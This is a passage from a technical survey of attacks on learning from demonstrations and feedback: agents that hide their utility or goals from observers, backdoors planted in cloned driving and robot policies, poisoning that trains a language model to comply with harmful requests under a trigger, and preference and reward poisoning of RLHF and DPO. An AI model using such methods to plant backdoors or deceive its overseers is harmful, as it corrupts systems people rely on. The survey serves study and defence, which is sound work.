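An agent sometimes prefers that an observer learn nothing from its behaviour. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers an agent that knows an adversary is applying IRL to its actions. The example is a radar that adapts its signal to the target it is tracking. An enemy who inferred the radar's utility function, the economists' counterpart of a reward function, could predict its strategy and jam the radar.

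The observer's method comes from economics and rests on a theorem by Sydney Afriat. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) explains it with the example of a shopper who has a fixed budget and faces changing prices. Suppose she has $12 a day. On Monday, apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys two apples and five loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys five apples and two loaves. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $9. Her Monday purchase implies that she prefers Monday's basket and her Tuesday purchase implies the opposite, so no utility function in which more is always better can explain both.

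Afriat's inequalities turn this into a general test. Let β_k be the basket she buys on day k and α_k the prices that day. The observer looks for a utility φ_k for each basket and a positive value λ_k for an extra dollar on each day, such that for every pair of days k and s

φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k α_k · (β_s − β_k)

In words, another basket can be better than the one she bought only if it would have cost more, and then by at most what the extra money was worth to her. A basket that would have cost less must be worse. Afriat proved that some utility function explains all her purchases if and only if such numbers exist. Usually many sets of numbers meet these conditions, so the observer has a range of possible utility functions, much like the feasible set in IRL.

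An agent can hide its utility function by passing this test only narrowly. Suppose the shopper's favourite purchases are eight apples and two loaves on Monday, and two apples and eight loaves on Tuesday. Each day, the other day's basket would have cost $18, $6 over her budget. If she instead buys six apples and three loaves on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, the other day's basket is only $3 over her budget. She is less happy, but if the two baskets are equally good to her, her true utility function now passes with about half the margin. An observer who treats a wide margin as a sign of a good estimate will have less confidence in the true function. Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm that lets the agent choose how far to shrink the margin, then looks for the way to do it that loses the least utility.

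In their 2022 paper, Pattanayak and colleagues hide the radar's resource limit instead of its utility function, because in that version the adversary controls the utility and tries to find the limit. They simulated 100 rounds with a signal of six components. The more the radar hid its limit, the further it had to exceed its budget, though they describe the violations as small compared with the effect on the adversary. The same three researchers had already shown how to hide the utility function in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), and *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) reports that a small deliberate loss of performance can largely hide both the utility function and the limit. Success in these papers is measured by the margin on the adversary's test, and the adversary does not suspect that the radar is misleading it. The 2021 paper leaves suspicious adversaries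 to future work.

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested observers who knew that an agent might be deceiving them. The agent headed for one of several possible destinations. One version chose moves that kept an observer's guesses as evenly spread as possible, and another mixed honest moves with irrational ones. The 69 participants identified the deceptive agent's goal less reliably than an honest agent's. The irrational version deceived them more but earned less reward. With both versions, the goal became clearer as the agent made more moves. The agent also had to mislead observers over only one trajectory, whereas IRL usually learns from many.

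## Other systems that learn from demonstrations

False demonstrations also corrupt learners other than maximum entropy IRL. In behavioural cloning they corrupt the policy itself, and in adversarial imitation they corrupt the discriminator that trains the policy. Much of the experimental work is on cloning, where researchers usually try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present. A policy with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they don't include the cue.

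### A backdoor in a copied driver

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted a backdoor in a policy that drives a simulated racing car. Their attacker can edit the demonstrations but cannot control how the designer trains on them. Once the car is driving, he can see how likely the policy is to take each action, and he can make a small visual cue appear in the car's camera image a limited number of times. He wants the cue to make the car accelerate, so he adds it to recorded images from moments when the driver accelerated. Security researchers call this a clean-label attack because he changes only the images and leaves every demonstrated action alone. Checking the actions will not reveal the attack, since the driver really did take them.

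The driver in this experiment was a program trained by reinforcement learning. Kalra and colleagues altered 5 per cent of the images in which it accelerated, or 2.31 per cent of all the data, and trained policies to imitate the altered data. When the cue was present, these policies accelerated 96 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for policies trained on clean data. Without the cue, the poisoned policies averaged a reward of 839 per drive, compared with 841 for the clean ones. A less conspicuous cue worked 80 per cent of the time. Normal driving became much worse only when the attacker altered more than 70 to 80 per cent of the acceleration images.

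Attackers with near-perfect control over single actions did not always do much harm. When the cue appeared at random moments, up to 100 times per drive, the average reward fell by only 5 per cent, from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road is harmless. When the attacker showed it only at moments when the policy very strongly favoured another action, the average fell to −4,732, although results varied widely between drives. With the less conspicuous cue, the same timing lowered the average from 858 to 577. One wrong action in a bend can take a cloned car off the road, and the demonstrations include no examples of how to recover from there.

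Kalra and colleagues describe their study as the first on dataset poisoning in imitation learning, but *BAFFLE* (2022) had already included behavioural cloning among nine methods that learn only from recorded data. The attacker altered a tenth of the data, including the recorded actions and rewards. Without the attacker's cue, performance fell by an average of 3.4 per cent over four tasks. Showing the cue at every tenth step lowered average returns by 20 per cent in a driving task and by 36 to 60 per cent in three robot-control tasks.

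### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a pre-trained model and train it further on demonstrations of the tasks they need, often by behavioural cloning. An attacker might want the robot to fail at its task, or to carry out a different task that the attacker chooses. Making the robot fail is much easier, so reported attack success rates mean little unless the reader knows which goal the attacker had.

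Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested both goals on three models in simulation, with 4 per cent of the demonstrations poisoned. BadVLA, an existing backdoor attack that aims only to cause failure, made an average of at least 98 per cent of tasks fail on each model. Their own attack, which aimed to steer the robot through a chosen sequence of actions, succeeded 75 per cent of the time on OpenVLA, 52 per cent on SpatialVLA and 48 per cent on π0-fast. Its success rate ranged from 10 to 100 per cent across models and sets of tasks, and was 50 per cent on a real robot arm.

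The highest figures from real robots also measure how often the robot fails. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, trained five types of model on five tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, and poisoned 10 per cent of the data. The cue was the arm's starting position, which a maintenance technician could set. With the cue, 89.5 to 98.3 per cent of attempts failed, depending on the model and task. Without it, the poisoned models succeeded on 79 to 97 per cent of attempts, at most 3.7 percentage points less often than models trained on clean data. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model. Guo and colleagues also suggest that the owner of a data set could plant such a response to prove that someone trained a model on it.

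Robots also fail without any attack, which makes some results hard to interpret. On a set of long simulated tasks, one of Guo and colleagues' poisoned models failed 51.7 per cent of the time without the cue, yet they report an attack success rate of 45.7 per cent with it. Either the cue caused no extra failures, or the attack success rate leaves out failures that would have happened anyway.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) achieved the harder goal of making the robot complete the attacker's task, and used far less data. They replaced five of 500 demonstrations for one set of simulated tasks. When the cue was present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4 per cent of attempts, although its written instruction had not changed. Without the cue, it completed its proper task in 95.2 per cent of attempts, compared with a published 97.6 per cent for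 the unpoisoned model.

They also compared their method with two simpler attacks at the same 1 per cent poisoning rate. The table gives averages over four models and four sets of tasks.

| Attack | Completes its own task, no cue | Fails its own task, cue present | Completes the attacker's task, cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 13% | 0% |
| GoBA | 82% | 80% | 13% |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 82% | 78% | 15% |
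| Huang and colleagues' attack | 87% | 93% | 78% |

With the simpler attacks, the robot nearly always moved towards the attacker's object but failed later, for example by lifting it and never putting it down properly. A few poisoned demonstrations were therefore enough to ruin a task, but they rarely made the robot complete the attacker's task instead. On OpenVLA, Li and colleagues reported 75 per cent success for their attack with 4 per cent of the data poisoned, while Huang and colleagues measured 11 per cent for the same attack with 1 per cent poisoned. Some of that gap may come from differences in the tasks and in how strictly the two teams defined success.

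The attack is harder than the figure of five demonstrations suggests. Huang and colleagues' attacker has full access to the model, fits the cue to it, and also controls the training, whereas someone who contributes recordings to a shared data set controls only the recordings. In tests on one model and one set of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task 69 per cent of the time with the fitted cue but without the special training procedure, and 20 per cent of the time with the special training but an ordinary cue. A contributor might be able to fit a cue if the developer starts from a publicly available model, but Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who controls only data.

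They tested the attack on a real robot arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 genuine ones in each of four tasks. With the cue, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own task in 72. Without the cue, it completed its own task in 48 of 80 trials, two fewer than an unpoisoned model. They did not test whether the backdoor works in unfamiliar surroundings.

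### Would a backdoor survive in a reward?

A backdoor should be easier to plant in a policy trained by behavioral cloning than in a learned reward function. Behavioral cloning trains the policy to predict the action from the input at each step separately, so a large network can learn an exception for inputs that contain the attacker's cue without changing its behavior on other inputs. A learned reward function has to fit someone's preferences between whole trajectories, and it may be unable to represent such an exception.

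Suppose a flag sometimes flies beside the puddle in the six-cell grid, and the attackers try to plant a backdoor by walking through the puddle only when the flag is up. If the features are still moves, puddles and goals, the learned reward cannot depend on the flag. The attackers' trips raise the puddle count, so the learned penalty for puddles shrinks slightly whether or not the flag is up.

The exception is possible if the reward function includes a feature for flagged puddles or is a neural network that can learn one. If the flag was up only on the attackers' trips, and nine in ten of those trips went through the water, the method infers a weight of +2.2 for a flagged puddle and leaves the ordinary puddle at −2.2. As with the flower bed, no honest demonstration contradicts the planted weight.

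Two obstacles remain. First, the planted reward has to outweigh the consequences of the planted behaviour. Kalra and colleagues' cloned car accelerates into a bend because it has learned to connect the cue with that action. An agent that maximises a learned reward would do so only if the reward for accelerating exceeded what it expected to lose by leaving the track. Second, the designer has to train a policy on the learned reward. If the cue never appears during that training, a neural-network policy doesn't practise responding to it, so the reward could contain a backdoor that the policy doesn't reliably act on. An agent that plans directly from the reward, as is possible in a small grid, would act on the backdoor without that practice.

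A backdoor that got past these obstacles could do more damage than one in a copied policy. A copied policy behaves normally until somebody shows it the cue, whereas a robot that earns 2.2 for every flagged puddle has a reason to look for flags, and to put one up if it can. This behaviour might also be easier to notice.

This argument is based on how the methods work, and there is little evidence to test it. *BAFFLE* compares cloning with methods that learn from recorded rewards, but its attacker changed those rewards to mark bad actions as good. None of its nine methods had to infer a reward from behaviour. Kalra and colleagues leave other kinds of imitation learning to future work, and there seems to be no published attempt to plant a backdoor in an inferred reward.

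### How a discriminator becomes a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, is an older relative of adversarial IRL and uses the same contest between a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, give the objective as

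min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where each E is an average over the steps taken by the expert or by the policy. The discriminator makes the sum large by giving high scores to the expert's steps and low scores to the policy's. The policy makes it small by earning high scores for itself. To train the policy by reinforcement learning, the designer can pay it −log(1 − D(s, a)) at each step, so the discriminator takes the place of the reward function. This reward changes throughout training because the discriminator keeps adjusting to the policy.

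For any given policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = p_data(s, a) / (p_data(s, a) + p_π(s, a))

where p_data and p_π are the frequencies of that state and action in the demonstrations and in the policy's own behaviour. The effect of poisoning follows from this formula. Take the earlier decision between a safe and an unsafe action, where genuine experts always choose the safe one and attackers, who supply a tenth of the data, always choose the unsafe one.

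| Policy chooses the unsafe action | D for safe | D for unsafe | Reward for safe | Reward for unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.64 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 10% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5% of the time | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

At first the policy gets more reward for safe actions. Once it chooses the unsafe action less often than that action appears in the demonstrations, the unsafe action brings more reward, because an unsafe step now looks more like the "expert" data than like the policy's own behaviour. Training settles where the policy chooses the unsafe action 10 per cent of the time, which matches the attackers' share of the demonstrations.

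An ideal learner of this kind therefore loses δ times the difference between the expert's return and the attacker's, as in Alipanah's identity. Here the result holds for any true reward, even one that the designer's features could not express, because the policy matches the frequencies of the states and actions themselves. An agent that maximises a fixed reward learned from the same data would never choose the unsafe action. Adversarial imitation lacks that protection, but it avoids the sudden collapse that the maximising agent suffers when attackers supply more than half the data. Real networks only approximate the ideal discriminator, and training may not converge.

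GAIL leaves no usable reward, so any corruption from false demonstrations remains only in the policy. Adversarial IRL keeps a reward, which they can also corrupt. Alipanah's attacks on adversarial IRL were meant to induce unsafe behaviour, but no figures for them are public. No paper seems to have reported a poisoning attack on either method.

### Perturbed inputs at run time

Several studies have instead attacked these learners after training, by slightly altering what the finished policy observes. These attacks measure how fragile the policy is, but not how easily false demonstrations could corrupt a reward.

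In 2022, *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reported that, in tasks with complex observations, policies from deep imitation learning and deep IRL were less robust to such alterations than policies from ordinary deep reinforcement learning. This suggests that inferring a reward does not make a policy more robust than training it on a hand-written reward.

Mohan and colleagues compared cloning with adversarial imitation on recordings from three road crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each model received 97 numbers describing a car, its lane and the surrounding traffic, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 time steps. With unaltered inputs, all the models had an average error of less than 8 centimetres. The table gives the increase in error at the end of the path, in metres, under the stronger of two standard attacks.

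| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Cloning, transformer | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial imitation | 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The ranking changes from one crossing to the next, and the averages differ by less than 10 centimetres. Mohan and colleagues conclude that adversarial imitation has no consistent advantage. However, their version closely resembled cloning, since it used the same network as the simple cloned model and trained on the same copying error, with the discriminator's output added. A policy trained only against a discriminator might have done better or worse.

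The size of the errors partly reflects the attack, which could change every input by up to 0.05, whatever that input measured. For a distance in metres, this is 5 centimetres. For the curvature of the lane, if it is measured in the usual inverse metres, the change is enough to make a straight lane look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The predictions never steered the car, so the test does not show whether a real vehicle would have drifted further or recovered.

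Li and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough comparison of run-time attacks and backdoors on the same robot models. One run-time attack made every task fail on OpenVLA but only 55 per cent on SpatialVLA and 25 per cent on π0-fast, whereas BadVLA's backdoor exceeded 98 per cent on all three. Someone who poisons the training data can create a weakness, so they don't have to depend on those the model already has, as a run-time attacker does.

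### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

The robot studies report poisoning as a share of the data. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger data sets offer some safety, because an attacker has to produce more false examples. But a larger model can learn from fewer examples, which would help the attacker.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. The backdoor worked at every model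 size with 250 documents but did not work with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

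Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. However, a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them came in the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success may depend on the number of separate updates on poisoned data.

They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers. Of their experiments, this is the closest to behavioural cloning from demonstrations. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, while poisoned examples taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changing the amount of clean data had little effect.

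Further training on clean data after the attack slowly weakened the backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, how quickly they weakened varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data. When Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned robot model for another 5,000 steps on clean demonstrations, its success at the attacker's task fell from 86 to 73 per cent, and its success at its intended task also fell.

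The robot and driving studies cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned demonstrations or on their share of the data, because they did not hold the number fixed while changing the amount of honest data. Huang and colleagues' five poisoned demonstrations were always about 1 per cent of the total. Souly and colleagues' results do not extend to models with more than 13 billion parameters, or to backdoors that require a long and coherent plan.

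Their finding is compatible with Alipanah's, where damage is proportional to the contamination share δ, because the two cases differ in what the honest data covers. Every honest walker in the six-cell grid has to choose whether to enter the puddle, so honest trips directly offset the saboteurs'. Ten saboteurs in a group of 100 weaken the puddle weight from −2.2 to −1.45, but ten in a group of 1,000 weaken it only to −2.1. A trigger phrase that appears in no honest document is more like the side gate in the flower-bed example. If 99,000 honest demonstrators, rather than 990, had started at the main gate, the attackers' share would have fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, but the flower-bed weight would still have been 4.2. A penalty on large weights could make the weight depend on the attackers' share again.

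Alipanah's bound on the average loss does not rule out such a backdoor. If the cue is rare, the backdoor adds almost nothing to the average loss, even if it does great harm when the cue appears.

### Rewards learned from expert answers

Fine-tuning a language model on expert answers is behavioural cloning, with the question as the state and the answer as the action. Developers can also use the experts' answers to learn a reward. One design applies adversarial imitation to text. A second model, called a critic, receives an expert's answer and the first model's answer to the same question and tries to identify the expert's. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly, and the first model earns one when the critic picks its answer instead. This design suits questions such as how to structure an essay, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

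Another kind of system learns a reward function that scores each step of reasoning and rates experts' worked solutions above the model's own attempts. The developer can train the model on these scores. She can also use the reward function later to choose the best of several candidate answers. False demonstrations could then do harm in another way, because a corrupted reward function could pick a bad answer even when the model usually gives good ones.

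In both designs, the learner treats whatever the experts wrote as the standard. Suppose a tenth of the expert answers to some medical question recommend a dangerous dose. If the model never recommends that dose, the critic can learn that any answer containing it came from an expert, and will reward the model for recommending it. An ideal model would end up recommending the dangerous dose a tenth of the time, by the same reasoning as in the table for GAIL. If no honest expert had answered the question, a handful of false answers could determine the reward for it, however many honest answers the data contained on other subjects.

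These predictions follow from the design of the methods, and nobody seems to have published a poisoning test of a critic or reasoning reward learned in this way. Souly and colleagues' experiments do not test the predictions, since all their models learned by copying text. A critic might pick up a false pattern from as few examples as those models did, but the false examples would then have to influence a second model through the critic's scores, and nobody has measured how much of the attack's effect would remain after that step.

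## Attacks on learning from comparisons and from numerical rewards

Judging which of two answers is better usually takes less effort than writing a good one, so developers also train language models on human comparisons. In preference poisoning, an attacker adds or alters comparisons, which can change what a model learns to write without the attacker providing any demonstrations. Reward poisoning also requires no demonstrations, because the attacker changes the numerical rewards that a learner receives.

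### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good answers. The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y). Finally, the developer trains the language model further so that its answers score highly.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers, each with a label for the one that somebody preferred. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labels:

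P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and each point of difference multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring answer is preferred by about 2.7. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change them.

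Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 90 prefer A. The gap between the two scores that best fits these comparisons is ln(90/10) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Maximum entropy IRL gave the same number when nine out of ten walkers went round the puddle. If an attacker flips ten of the labels that favour A, the split becomes 80 to 20 and the gap shrinks to ln 4, or about 1.4. Flipping 40 labels instead would reduce the gap to zero.

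If an attacker can only add comparisons, the 90 honest votes for A remain, so he needs 80 false votes against A to erase the gap.

| False labels | Gap if he flips existing labels | Gap if he adds new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 80 | −2.20 | 0 |

How a smaller reward gap affects the language model depends on the last step of training. Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A nine times as often as B with honest labels and four times as often with ten flipped labels. If β is 0.1, it gives A almost every time in both cases.

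In another method, best-of-N, the language model writes several answers to each question and is fine-tuned on the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so false labels affect the choice between A and B only if they reverse which one scores higher. The same is true when a robot chooses between A and B by maximising a learned reward.

### Teaching a chatbot to advertise

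*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could make a language model praise or disparage a chosen subject by adding false comparisons to a public data set, with no control over how developers use it. The subjects were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. Google's PaLM 2 model rewrote good answers to mention the subject in the chosen tone. Most of the false comparisons ranked a rewritten answer above one that people had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the wrong tone.

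The attacker added 3,500 false comparisons (1 per cent) to about 349,000 taken from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6 per cent) to 44,000 comparisons of assistant replies. The developer in this set-up also fine-tuned the language model on the preferred answers, so the false data reached both the reward model and the language model.

The table shows how often each reward model scored a rewritten answer above the original answer that people had preferred.

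| Data set and tone | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Assistant replies, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Reddit, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Reddit, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

None of the training pairs compared a rewritten answer with a preferred one, so the reward models had generalised from the false comparisons. The clean and poisoned models each agreed with the human labels on about 72 per cent of ordinary held-out pairs, so a developer who checked only this figure would see nothing wrong.

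Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model with three rounds of best-of-N, using 32 answers per question. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers the attacker wanted rose from round to round and ended at 10 per cent or more. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks that aimed for praise, the final model praised the subject in answer to at least 95 per cent of test questions. Attacks that aimed for criticism worked less well, and in five of them the final share of critical answers was 3 per cent or less.

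Repeated selection explains how so few comparisons could have such a large effect. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already produced wanted answers more than 5.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, a batch of 32 answers has an 82 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the reward model always ranked that answer first, one round of selection would raise the share of wanted answers from about 5 to about 82 per cent. Real reward models are less consistent, but one round still doubled the share in most experiments.

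The most successful attacks were also conspicuous, since people would soon notice a chatbot that mentions Coca-Cola in nearly every answer. An attacker might prefer a chatbot that mentions it only when somebody asks about drinks, but Baumgärtner and colleagues left this to future work. Their language model is also small and old by current standards.

### Separate data for the two models

Baumgärtner and colleagues also had clean reward models choose among answers written by the poisoned language models. After fine-tuning, and after one round of best-of-N, the clean reward models picked few of the answers the attacker wanted, although the poisoned reward models picked them from the same candidates. This suggests that a developer can defend against the attack by training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the language model's data. An attacker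 who reaches one source would then corrupt only one of the two models.

The test supports this defence only in part. The clean reward models ranked answers, but nobody trained a language model on their choices, so the effect of three rounds of such training is unknown. Once most of the candidate answers mentioned the subject, the clean models also picked answers that mentioned it. Using separate sources also does not protect against someone who contributes to both.

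A clean reward model is not necessarily neutral either. On the Reddit data, the clean model scored the rewritten answers above the preferred ones 62 to 67 per cent of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished prose than the average Reddit user. An attacker with a good writing tool could benefit from this without altering the reward model's data.

### The cost of forcing a whole policy

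*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a more ambitious attack than getting a brand name into most answers. It studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to make the learner adopt an entire policy of the attacker's choosing. It assumes that the attacker knows the environment and the learning method, that the reward is linear in known features with weights ω, and that the attacker can find a pair of answers whose features differ in any way he likes. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

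The attacker's false comparisons can all be copies of one well-chosen pair. Let x be the gap between the two answers' scores under the weights he wants to plant. Each copy then supports those weights with a force of x/(1 + eˣ), which peaks at about 0.278 when x is about 1.28. The force is weak when x is small, because the two answers barely differ and the label carries little information. It is also weak when x is large, because the reward model already predicts the label.

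The false comparisons also have to overcome a penalty on large weights, of strength λ. If there is no honest data, the attacker needs at most

λ‖ω†‖² / 0.278

comparisons, where ω† stands for the planted weights. With λ = 1 and weights of length 3, this comes to 33. With n honest comparisons of single answers already in the data, the bound becomes

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖) / 0.278

For 1,000 honest comparisons, this is about 21,600.

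That number of false comparisons is always enough, but an attacker may need far fewer. The bound covers the worst case, in which every honest comparison counts against the attacker's policy as strongly as possible. If the honest data already led to that policy, he would need none. In a later paper, Yang, Xu and Lai interpret the result as showing that the attacker *needs* a number proportional to the amount of honest data, but an upper bound can't establish that. The theory also doesn't limit how conspicuous the attack may be, and thousands of copies of the same comparison would be easy to spot.

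Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. In place of a score, DPO uses β log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)), where π is the model in training and μ is the reference model. An answer therefore counts as highly rated if training has made it more likely. For DPO without honest data, the attacker needs about

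λ‖θ† − θ_μ‖² / 0.278

comparisons, where θ† and θ_μ are the parameters of his target policy and of the reference model. Here Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches. When honest data is present, the lower bound falls by one for each honest comparison, so for a large data set it says nothing.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. This seems to be due to DPO's stronger penalty rather than its lack of a reward model. If both methods use the same features, substituting ω = β(θ − θ_μ) turns the DPO loss into the reward model's loss, except that the penalty is 1/β² times as strong. With β = 0.1, the same penalty coefficient λ therefore penalizes the DPO learner 100 times as strongly. A developer who raised the reward model's λ by that factor would get the same resistance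 to attack, but both learners would then respond equally weakly to honest comparisons.

### Flipping labels that already exist

Some attackers cannot add comparisons but can change the labels on existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows which labels such an attacker should flip when the developer uses DPO to train a policy whose scores, before they are converted to probabilities, are linear in known features.

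Their method relies on the fact that flipping a label changes the total pull on the scores by exactly 1, whatever probability p the model currently gives that label. The original label pulls the scores in its own direction with force 1 − p, and the flipped label pulls the other way with force p. In the example with A and B, when the gap between their scores is zero, each of the 90 votes for A pulls with force 0.5 and each of the 10 votes for B pulls back with the same force, which leaves a net pull of 40. The attacker can cancel this with 40 flips. He would need 80 added comparisons to do the same, because each contributes only 0.5.

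When there are many features, each flip shifts the training signal by a fixed vector, equal to β times the difference between the two answers' features. The attacker has to find a small set of flips whose vectors add up to the desired shift. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Yang and colleagues offer two partial solutions. One is a slow method from lattice theory, and the other is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the flip whose vector points closest to the direction still needed.

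They also give conditions under which no attack with K flips can work. Let G be the length of the required shift, B the largest shift from any one flip, and μ the greatest overlap in direction between any two flips, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. The attack must fail, up to a small tolerance, if

G² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

With 100 flips, the attacker can produce a shift of at most 10B if all the vectors are at right angles, and up to 100B if they are parallel. Diverse comparisons therefore protect the developer. But μ depends only on the most similar pair in the data, so two near-duplicate questions bring it close to 1 and make the condition nearly useless. Yang and colleagues give a second condition that depends on the data as a whole.

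In a test on 50 comparisons from the same Reddit collection, both methods found all seven target flips. The greedy method took about a seventh of a millisecond and the lattice method took 0.69 seconds. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, on a scale where completely different policies are normally 2 apart. Flipping 14 per cent of the labels therefore shifted about 11 per cent of the probability. In a larger test, with ten flips to find among 401 comparisons, the greedy method did better when the comparisons were more diverse.

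Yang and colleagues built each target by choosing some flips and calculating the policy they would produce, so every target was reachable. The tests show that an attacker can quickly find a suitable set of flips when one exists, but not that a few flips can produce a policy anyone would want to plant. The exact identity also fails for neural-network policies, where the effect of a flip changes as the network trains.

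### Changing the numbers themselves

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who changes the reward for a step from r to r + δ, and asked how large δ has to be for the attack to succeed. In their main example, an agent moves along a row of five cells. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each cell and updates the estimates after every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long-run value of going right from the leftmost cell is about 0.14 higher than that of walking into the wall.

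An attacker who changes the reward at every step, by at most Δ each time, can move a long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − 0.9) = 10Δ. He can close a gap of up to 20Δ by raising the value of the wall and lowering the value of going right. He therefore fails if Δ is below 0.0069, however long he continues. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple attack succeeds if Δ is above 0.132. Their theory does not cover values in between, but attacks did work in their experiments at 0.1.

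The simple attack is non-adaptive. The attacker decides in advance what false reward to give for each action in each state, regardless of what the agent has learned. An adaptive attacker watches the agent's value estimates and adjusts each reward to them, which can be much faster. With fixed false rewards, the agent reaches remote states only by chance, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker first rewards the agent for moving to the target state and then changes its behaviour there. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that the attacker targets few of them and can make large changes to the rewards.

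Zhang and colleagues counted the steps, out of 100,000, at which the agent did not yet have the policy the attacker wanted. Their hand-designed adaptive attack took 30.4 steps on average, and the simple non-adaptive one took 9,430. But the adaptive attack could change each reward by up to 1, while the non-adaptive attack could change it by only 0.2. When both kinds of attack had the same limit, Δ, the best adaptive attack took 13 steps at Δ = 1 but had no advantage at Δ = 0.1. Watching the learner helps mainly when the attacker can also change each reward by as much as the reward for reaching the goal.

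An attacker who corrupts a stored data set has fewer options. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) studies an attacker who edits recorded rewards without knowing which algorithm will learn from them, and who must limit both the largest single change and the total change. Good algorithms for learning from recorded data avoid actions that the data does not cover, so he cannot steer the learner towards unrecorded behaviour. He looks for good and bad policies that the recordings do cover, and edits the rewards so that the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad. Xu and colleagues report that this worked in most cases against leading algorithms on standard simulated tasks. Someone who poisons demonstrations is not limited to behaviour already in the data, because he can record the bad behaviour himself.

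### Which environments can be attacked

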